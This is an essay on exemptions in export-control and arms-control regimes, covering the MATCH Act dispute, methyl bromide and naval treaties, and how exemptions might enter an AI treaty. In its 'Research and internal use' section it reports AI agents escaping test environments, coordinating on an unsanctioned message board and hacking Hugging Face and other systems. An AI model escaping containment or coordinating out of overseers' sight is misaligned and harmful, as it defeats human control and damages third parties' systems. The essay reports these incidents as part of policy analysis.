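The Dutch government's main objection is that the bill would let another country decide Dutch export policy. In May 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, said that each country was responsible for its own laws. On 18 November Stanciuc reported the foreign ministry's view that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". According to Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He said that if Congress passed the bill, the Dutch government would ask the US administration not to enforce it.

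The financial objection is almost as prominent. Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. The investment bank JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. ASML could survive that loss, since demand for AI chips brought it record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. But it is the most valuable listed firm in Europe, and one Dutch member of parliament called the act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy".

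Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has an industrial stake because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls were effective, that nothing was leaking, and that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely with the United States on an equal footing.

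The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 3 December 2026) summarises the letter as a warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposed restrictions "extremely unwise" while visiting the French president in Paris. IO+ reported that Sjoerdsma would hold talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill.

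Japan has as much reason to object, because the bill would also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, but its government has not campaigned publicly against it as the Dutch government has. Japan has a worse relationship with Beijing than the Netherlands does. In September 2026 it protested against new Chinese trade measures on a key chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). It therefore has less to gain from a public quarrel with Washington over sales to China, and may prefer to negotiate quietly.

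### Cooperation in Pax Silica

While opposing the bill, the Netherlands agreed to work more closely with the United States on supply chains. In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to rely less on China for the materials and manufacturing behind chips and AI. The original signatories of its non-binding declaration were Japan, the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands at first took part as a "non-signing partner".

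Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration for the Netherlands in June 2026, on the same trip to Washington on which he lobbied against the MATCH Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*. If the chip sales had made the Dutch generally unwilling to work with Washington, they would probably have stayed out. But they gave up little by joining, since the declaration does not oblige ASML to forgo any sales.

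### Did the chip sales change what the allies did?

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to have loosened its equipment controls since the H20 decision. The Dutch controls of 2023 and the later additions are still in force, but the Dutch now openly refuse to tighten them further on American terms. The carve-out caused that refusal only if the Dutch would otherwise have agreed.

Critics predicted that the United States would lose leverage over its allies. In July 2025 Kaushik said that approving the H20 could undermine American credibility with the Dutch and the Japanese, because Washington was asking them to match its controls and might decide to sell the next day for a better trade deal. Dutch behavior is consistent with that prediction, since the Netherlands has kept its existing commitments but refused new ones. The timing also fits, because the Dutch additions of September 2024 and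 April 2025 both came before the H20 approval.

But the Dutch were reluctant before the American sales. Their government criticised the American restrictions in 2023, and in August 2024 Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said it would weigh ASML's economic interests when deciding on further controls. The American request also changed. Washington negotiated the 2023 controls privately and let each ally write its own. The MATCH Act would set a deadline, cover more DUV machines, restrict their servicing and penalise refusal. Europeans resisted American claims over their companies in much the same way during the pipeline dispute of 1982, and the American grain sales they could have cited then seem to have made little difference.

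In their reported statements on the MATCH Act, Dutch and EU officials cite sovereignty, consultation between allies and ASML's business, but do not mention Nvidia. If resentment of the H200 sales were an important motive, they could easily make that argument in parliament. But they have a reason not to, because Washington could respond to a complaint about inconsistency by stopping its own chip sales, which would leave ASML no better off. The AI Overwatch Act is already a step in that direction, and Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act did not soften when Congress began considering the two together in July. That is weak evidence that the Dutch want to keep their own sales more than they want equal sacrifice, although the combined package might still let some H200s through.

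The other channels have even less support. For futility to apply, American sales would have to have made the allies' controls pointless, but 20,000 chips add little to China's computing power, while a lithography machine can keep producing chips for years. For competition to apply, American exporters would have to be taking business from allied ones. Instead, Nvidia's foreign partners gain from its Chinese sales, because the Taiwanese factories that make its chips buy their lithography machines from ASML, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory.

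It is a little more plausible that the H200 decision set a precedent. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The administration made a similar argument for selling chips, and American officials would find it awkward to dismiss Dassen's version after the H200 decision. However, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, was already making the same point in January 2023, when Washington was still tightening its chip controls.

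Comparing the two allies also suggests that the chip sales were not the main cause. Both saw the United States make the same exemption, yet only the Dutch have fought the MATCH Act in public. The differences between them, such as the Netherlands' support within the EU and Japan's disputes with China, explain this better. The sales might still have affected private talks, where an ally that thought American demands had become less credible could take longer to answer them without outsiders seeing it.

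The American leadership is divided too. The president exempted the chips, while Congress is demanding stricter controls on machines. According to the Taiwanese summary, the White House told European officials that the MATCH Act was Congress's initiative. A Dutch minister can therefore ask the administration not to enforce a law it may not have wanted. The request has some hope of success because the administration has shown that it will trade controls for other things.

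If Congress passes the act and the administration enforces it, Dutch and Japanese exports will face stricter controls whether or not their governments agree. The common rule would then look stronger, but it would be harder to tell whether the allies still supported it or were complying only because American law required them to.

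## Exceptions that did not spread

CoCom lasted 44 years with an exceptions procedure in constant use. This fits the view of some political scientists that exemptions can help an agreement last. If a government can set a rule aside in a bad year by accepting some penalty, it may comply again the next year instead of abandoning the rule for good.

### Why an exit should have a price

An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two countries that have promised each other low tariffs. Each government can gain by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its promise. The gain varies unpredictably from year to year, depending on whether an industry gets into trouble and lobbies hard for protection.

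If the agreement has no escape clause and any cheating ends it permanently, both governments keep their promises only if

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Here *d* is again the weight a member gives to the next period, *G* is the most a government could gain by cheating in one period, and *L* is what it loses in each later period as a result. In the embargo example, cooperation was worth 10 a period and collapse left each follower with 3, so *L* is 7. If cheating never gains more than 2, *d* must exceed 0.22. If cheating would gain 20 in one bad year out of ten, *d* must exceed 0.74, even though the gain in the other nine years is still at most 2. A government with a *d* of 0.7 would cheat in the first bad year, and the agreement would end.

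Suppose a government can pay a fee to break the rule for one period and then return to compliance. With a *d* of 0.7, the future of the agreement is worth about 16 to it, ignoring any effect of the exemptions themselves. If the fee is below 2, the government pays it every year and the rule has no effect. If the fee is above 16, the government prefers to quit in a bad year. Between those figures, it complies in ordinary years and pays in bad ones, and the agreement survives. Nobody has to force payment, since a government that wants the others to keep cooperating will pay openly. An international body only has to confirm the payment.

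Trade law offers some evidence that governments use an exception less when they must compensate others for it. Under Article XIX of the GATT, a government that protected a struggling industry had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Governments invoked the article 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970. Many also pressed foreign exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". In the 1990s the members banned those arrangements and suspended the right to retaliate during a measure's first three years, hoping to draw governments back to Article XIX. So a demanding escape clause does not reduce the total number of exemptions if members have an easier alternative.

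The theory fits restrictive regimes less well than trade. Rosendorff and Milner assume two identical countries, but a fee that deters a small member may be trivial for a leading one. They also note that arms control treaties mostly let a party withdraw but not temporarily suspend its obligations, and they suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in that field. Permanence may matter just as much, because a government can lower a tariff again but cannot recall a machine tool sold to an embargoed buyer.

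### What treaties usually contain

Temporary escape clauses are less common than their prominence in trade law suggests. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2020) uses a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. The average agreement has a withdrawal clause and a finite duration but no escape clause. More than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a finite duration. States therefore get most of their flexibility from expiry dates and the right to leave. Most agreements also give the other parties time to adjust to a withdrawal. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau, nearly three-quarters required more than four months' notice, according to figures that Finke cites.

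Koremenos argues that states choose terms such as escape clauses to suit the problem they face. If so, agreements with escape clauses differ from those without them from the start, and comparing how long the two groups last would not show the clauses' effect. The history of particular exemptions is more informative.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into the soil before planting to kill insects, weeds and fungi. Between 50 and 95 per cent of it escapes into the atmosphere, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*, and damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005 but let them apply for critical-use exemptions.

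American growers who wanted to keep using methyl bromide applied to the EPA, and the government decided which uses to nominate. A committee of technical experts reviewed the nominations and made recommendations, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided at their annual meeting, and the EPA then issued a rule for the year. Each round took up to three years. Under the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use counted as critical only if losing the gas would cause significant market disruption and the grower had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment.

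European governments objected to the first American request. The protocol had limited developed countries to 30 per cent of their baseline in 2003 and 2004, and the United States asked for 39 per cent in 2005, the year the ban was due to start. The parties could not agree in Nairobi in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March, where they capped new American production at 30 per cent and left users to take the rest from stocks.

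The American baseline, its consumption in 1991, was about 25,500 tonnes, which gives the approximate tonnages below.

| Year | Requested (% of baseline) | Approved (% of baseline) | Approved (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 9,400 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 3,200 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2,100 |
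| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 600 |

The United States asked for 1.7 per cent for 2014. By 2016, the last year of the American exemption, only Californian strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork still qualified.

In its early years the exemption looked like a typical carve-out for the leading member. For 2006 the parties initially allowed the United States to produce or import 6,898 tonnes, compared with 3,225 for the European Community and a combined total of about 1,600 for the other countries listed in *Critical use exemptions* (UN Environment Programme, 2004). At the start of each year from 2005 to 2008, American companies also held stocks from before the ban that exceeded the total approved for that year. This made it harder to argue that growers needed new production.

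But other members did not respond by asking for ever more. The European Community, the next-largest user, stopped requesting exemptions after 2008.

### Why the exemption shrank

The parties approved between 86 and 95 per cent of each American request, so their cuts explain little of the decline. It happened mostly because the United States asked for less each year. The most obvious reason is that growers had substitutes. They could sterilise some soils with steam or use other chemicals, and the EPA gave priority to approving alternatives.

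Because exemptions had to be renewed each year, those substitutes led to smaller exemptions. Growers had to show again each year that no feasible alternative existed, which a permanent exemption would not have required. Publicity added to the pressure. The parties' decisions listed uses by country and crop, so other governments and environmental groups could ask why a particular crop still needed the gas. UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) even lists 7.07 tonnes for American dried beans.

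The protocol's trade rules discouraged members from leaving. They bar parties from trading ozone-depleting substances with states outside the treaty, so a country that left to avoid the limits would have lost its foreign suppliers. This mattered less to the United States, which made its own methyl bromide, than to countries that imported it.

A separate exemption in the same treaty helps to show what renewal contributed. Exporters and port authorities may use methyl bromide to fumigate goods for quarantine or shortly before shipment, and the parties set no annual limit on these uses. World use for these purposes has stayed roughly level, while critical uses have almost disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because importing countries sometimes require methyl bromide, but it suggests that critical uses did not decline simply because the gas was becoming obsolete.

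### The escalator clause of 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited the size of warships built by Britain, the United States and France. Japan had walked out of the negotiations. The parties knew their limits would be dangerous if Japan built a larger battleship than theirs, so they included a remedy in the treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces in *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

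The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty, including Japan, had not accepted 14 inches by April 1937. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose. Under Article 25, known as the escalator clause, if an outsider built or authorised a ship over the limits, any party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, then consult them for three months to keep the departures small. After that, every party was free to depart, subject to whatever they had agreed.

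In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan about its building plans. Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, reports that Japan refused to give information or assurances. Washington hesitated to invoke Article 25. According to a State Department telegram, there was no completely convincing evidence that Japan had exceeded the limits, although Japan's secrecy was itself a threat to American security. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, preferred Article 26, which only let a party change its building programme for the current year.

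Britain and the United States gave notice under Article 25 at the end of March. Britain cited reports of large Japanese battleships, and Japan had in fact laid down the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that, according to *Navy Strength*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past.

On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty said this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on. The United States had at first wanted no upper limit. Britain announced that it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being and asked other European navies to do the same. Germany, which had its own naval agreement with Britain, accepted the new limit on the same day.

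The clause therefore let the parties respond to an outsider without each choosing its own limit. It did not restore the old limit, since the departures were to last until the treaty expired. It was tested only briefly, because war broke out fourteen months later and the treaty let belligerents suspend their obligations.

An earlier escalator clause, in the London treaty of 1930, did lead members to follow one another. In 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it was due to scrap. The United States and Japan then kept extra ships too, as the State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* (1936) records. Japan's share included 15,000 tons of submarines. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) observed that Britain's decision was only the ostensible reason for the other two, and that the real reasons lay in Japanese policy in Asia. The extra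 tonnage mattered little because the treaty expired at the end of that year.

### Comparing the cases

| Exemption | Who decided | Duration | Price to the user | Public? | Other members' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, 2005–2016 | All parties, after technical review | One year at a time | Fresh evidence every year | Yes | Europe stopped asking; total use fell |
| Naval escalator, 1938 | Each party, after consultation | Until the treaty expired | Notice, reasons and a three-month wait | Yes | Agreed a common higher limit |
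| CoCom exceptions for China, 1954–57 | Often the seller, which notified the others later | One shipment | None | No | Used them more, then ended the stricter controls |
| American veto on chemical inspections, 1998 | Congress | Indefinite | None | Yes | India passed a similar law |
| Nuclear waiver for India, 2008 | All members | Indefinite | None for suppliers | Yes | Did little to stop Chinese sales to Pakistan |
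| American reading of the missile rules, 2020 | The president | Indefinite | None | Yes | No known imitators |

The methyl bromide and naval exemptions differ from those that caused trouble mainly in what they required of the user, and the methyl bromide exemption also lapsed unless the parties renewed it. The American chip licences are at the opposite extreme, because the government granting the exemption collects a quarter of the revenue. Publicity does not explain the difference, since governments announced most of the exemptions that caused trouble. Collective approval is not enough to prevent trouble either, since all the nuclear suppliers approved the waiver for India.

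Six cases are too few to show that making a country give something up for an exception, or setting an expiry date, prevents erosion. The American change to the missile rules had neither condition, and it apparently did not spread.

### Do exemptions shrink only when the good loses its value?

Methyl bromide may have been an easy case. Farmers needed less of it every year because they had other ways to kill pests, so any exemption would probably have dwindled. Advanced chips or new weapons may instead become more valuable, which would increase the pressure for exemptions.

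The objection is largely right about why the exemption almost disappeared. No review committee could have cut American use by 94 per cent in eight years if strawberry growers had had no alternative. But the substitutes existed partly because the ban gave chemical companies and growers a reason to develop them, and growers had to switch because the rules allowed critical uses only where there was no alternative. The unlimited quarantine exemption put no such pressure on its users.

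Where a restricted good or practice stayed valuable, exemptions did not shrink, but members sometimes limited them. Navies were still judged by their battleships in 1938, and the parties raised the limit on battleship size by 29 per cent rather than abandon it. Industries continued to want protection from imports, but governments invoked the GATT's burdensome escape clause only three or four times a year. They used easier methods far more often.

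The chip sales support the sceptic's view that exceptions spread, because the United States went from licensing the H20 to licensing the far more powerful H200 within five months. No other government had to approve the change, and the licences had no expiry date that would have forced the US government to justify it again.

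## Where exemptions would enter an AI treaty

No binding treaty limits the capability of AI systems or the computation used to train them. But existing AI laws, companies' safety policies and the first talks between the United States and China show which exemptions governments and companies would probably want.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

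The U.S. and China did not announce what counts as an incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions that the November round would need to settle, including which risks are "major", which incidents a government must report and how fast, and what happens if it fails to report one.

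Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for November.

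Neither government presents the dialogue as the beginning of a treaty. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry wants to continue the dialogue but thinks the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

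Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. So China could be the target of a denial agreement and a partner in a self-restraint agreement at the same time. The Soviet Union was in the same position when the United States withheld computers from it through CoCom while agreeing with it to limit missile defences under the ABM Treaty.

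### Military and national security use

The most specific commitment from Shenzhen concerned military decisions, and its wording already leaves room for an exemption. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview describes a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the narrower rule, a government could automate every smaller operation and still comply.

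Existing AI law goes further and excludes most military use. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI may become. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, regulates AI products and the general-purpose models behind them, and like the convention it contains broad exclusions.

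| Activity | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Excluded | Excluded if the system is exclusively for military or defence purposes |
| National security | A party need not apply the convention, but must respect international law | Excluded if the system is exclusively for national security |
| Research before release | Excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Excluded, except for testing in real-world conditions |

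Defence exclusions matter less in laws that mainly protect citizens and consumers than they would in a treaty on dangerous capabilities. Governments would join such a treaty partly because they fear one another's military AI, and a defence exclusion would exempt the systems they fear most.

Military and civilian AI are also hard to separate, because both can run on the same model. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which build the leading American models. The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a commercial system stays within the law even if an army also uses it. The same wording in a treaty would give governments a reason to commission separate military models, which would be exempt.

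Only the few states that can train frontier models would gain much from a defence exclusion, even though every party to the treaty could claim it. Those states would also keep their exempt work secret, so the other members could not tell how large the exemption had become.

### Research and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

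The companies may be able to rely on the AI Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions", which it defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A developer can argue that it meant to keep the agents in a simulated environment and that they left by accident. On that reading, the exemption protects a developer whose containment fails, but not one that openly tests the same system on real targets.

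The Commission could reply that the exemption does not apply if the agents ran on models that the companies had already put on the European market. The Council of Europe's wording would be harder for a developer to rely on, because it depends on how the testing could affect people's rights, whatever the developer intended.

The AI Act also leaves much internal use alone. According to one of its recitals, which guide how courts and officials read the law, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used its strongest model only for research on the next one could argue that it met both conditions.

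The US–China talks could produce a similar gap. Bessent expects the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. But a treaty that applied only at release would not restrict models that companies kept to themselves. The most advanced developers would benefit most because they have the most unreleased work.

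### Inspection access

An inspector checking compliance with an AI treaty might ask to see a company's computing records, its training methods or the model itself. The AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code, but the Commission must protect trade secrets.

AI companies would have more reason than chemical companies to resist a treaty's inspectors, some of whom might come from a rival state. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that fits on portable storage. An inspector who copied the weights would have the capability itself, whereas a chemical plant inspector leaves with at most samples and notes.

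The American law on chemical weapons inspections lets the president veto an inspection and bans the export of samples. For AI, a legislature might similarly demand a veto over visits to data centres and a ban on taking weights or records off the site. Defence contracts would make a veto easier to justify, because a company's civilian and classified work might share buildings, staff and chips.

The ban on chemical weapons survived the American exemptions, but that is only modest reassurance for an AI treaty. Chemical weapons were losing their military value, so members had little to fear from a site they could not inspect. An uninspected data centre, however, could contain its owner's most valuable technology.

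### Limits that members can reread or outgrow

A compute threshold restricts AI models based on the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes extra duties on its developer. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides. This works like an exception by consent, with the Commission deciding instead of the other treaty members.

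A treaty with a fixed computation threshold would weaken over time even if nobody asked for an exception, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for three years, a developer could stay under the limit with a model that would have required about 23 times the limit when the treaty was signed.

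A government could also reinterpret what counts as training. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, or improve a finished model by rewarding it for completing tasks. If the government counted only the original training run, a developer could move more of the computation into later stages. Nvidia did something similar when it designed the H20 to stay under US limits on chip exports.

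On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies limit how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The companies would raise the limit in stages, each time after showing adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each piece of text that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

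perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A developer could then make a model better at writing software or planning an attack without making it much better at predicting text.

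The choice of test would also leave room for reinterpretation. A model's score depends on which passages the tester uses and how the tester splits them, so a government could comply under its own method but not under another. The 2018 American proposal on drones would have avoided this kind of dispute by including an agreed way of measuring speed.

### Duties that lapse when a rival proceeds

Some AI companies' policies let them loosen their own safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

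Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous capability level without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

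Both companies have said that competition does not justify recklessness. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman also slowed OpenAI's development that month and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

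A state would probably want the same protection against a rival outside the treaty, or against a member it suspected of cheating. The escalator clause of 1936 gave the naval powers that protection, but only after three months of consultation. The companies' policies don't require consultation, and each company decides for itself whether its competitor has gone too far. A treaty clause modeled on these policies would be a self-judging exception, and it would be easy to invoke because a government can nearly always find some evidence that a rival is working on more capable AI.

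### When an exempted lead grows

Whether other members tolerate any of these exemptions depends partly on how fast the exempt state pulls ahead. A country that sells grain to an embargoed buyer gains little beyond that year's revenue, but one that exempts its AI research could use the resulting systems to speed up its next round of research, since AI already does part of the work of building its successors.

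Suppose a follower gains 10 a year from an agreement and loses 1 in the first year by falling behind the exempt leader. If the yearly loss stays at 1, the follower never has a reason to leave. If it grows by a fifth every year, it exceeds 10 in the fourteenth year. If it doubles every year, it reaches 16 in the fifth. A follower that expects this has a reason to leave earlier, while it can still catch up. In the earlier model, a small carve-out that only weakens compliance in the proportional case can therefore grow until it has the same effect as crossing the threshold.

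AI leads may not grow in this way. Followers can hire a leader's staff, read its publications and study its products. Research also needs chips, which a leader cannot produce with better ideas alone. The faster techniques spread, the more an AI exemption resembles an ordinary one, which gives a temporary advantage that other members might accept.

### When members cannot see who is cheating

Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but software improvements are easy to hide. Inspectors may also struggle to tell whether a visible data centre is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

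The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to advocates of racing (3 each for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone and 2 each once both race) allow a rough estimate of how fast detection must be to deter cheating. If the game is repeated and the payoffs are treated as amounts rather than just a ranking, mutual restraint holds only if the states give the next period at least half the weight of the present one. A government that values each year at 80 per cent of the one before would therefore comply if its rival could detect cheating and respond within about three years. The threat of a later race would not deter a state that could build an unassailable lead in less time than that.

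The Soviet Union hid a much larger exemption for longer. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspection system, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) documents 66 deaths. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. The United States had publicly voiced suspicion of a violation since 1980, but it did not leave the convention or resume making biological weapons, which it had given up in 1969 because it saw little use for them. It might be less patient about a suspected violation involving a technology it considered decisive.

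Uncertainty can also break an agreement that nobody has violated. In the threshold case, if members thought they could tolerate one exempt military programme but not two, a false report of a second would be enough to start a race.

### When one developer's accident harms everyone

The Sverdlovsk leak killed people in the country that had broken the rule. A serious AI accident might cross borders, and that risk would give even an exempt leader a reason to be careful. The same risk means that followers' restraint can still be worthwhile after the leader has exempted itself.

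Suppose every programme that ignores the limit has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone. If only the exempt leader ignores the limit, the risk is 10 per cent. If one follower ignores it too, the risk rises to 19 per cent. By complying, the follower prevents 9 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the 10 it would prevent if the leader also complied. This is close to the proportional case with a small leak. The follower's compliance would prevent almost no risk only if the leader's programme were almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

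Misuse is closer to the threshold case. If an exempt member releases a model that anyone can download and use to help make biological weapons, other members protect almost nobody by withholding theirs. Anthropic's old argument that it would add little to the total risk is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents, where each additional developer adds another chance of disaster.

The risk of accidents also supports the view that racing is not in states' interest. Even on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own payoffs, a state whose rival is already racing gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Their argument is therefore more reassuring to a government that fears cheating than to one whose rival has openly exempted itself. Adding the accident risk can make holding back the better choice for a follower. If joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points,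 a follower does better to hold back if it considers the catastrophe more than about 11 times as bad as falling behind.

A government that estimated each programme's risk at one in a thousand would need to consider the catastrophe about a thousand times as bad, so the argument depends heavily on estimates that experts dispute. ABC News reported that one Anthropic safety researcher saw a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone over the next decade. Trump has played down the need to slow AI development, and told reporters the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

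## Design features that limit the damage

The drafters of an AI treaty cannot stop its leading members from wanting exemptions, but they can decide who grants an exemption, how long it lasts, what a member loses by using it and what the other members may do in response. Two proposals for limiting the computation used to train AI differ widely on these points.

### Two proposals for a limit on training

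*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

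The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times that for its V3 model, so the ban covers runs of a size that developers had already reached by 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Within 120 days, each party must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with almost the same processing score as the H200, which the United States now licenses for export to China. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

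An Executive Council governs the treaty, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical body that sets limits and coordinates inspections. The Council can also amend the treaty for all parties without asking the others.

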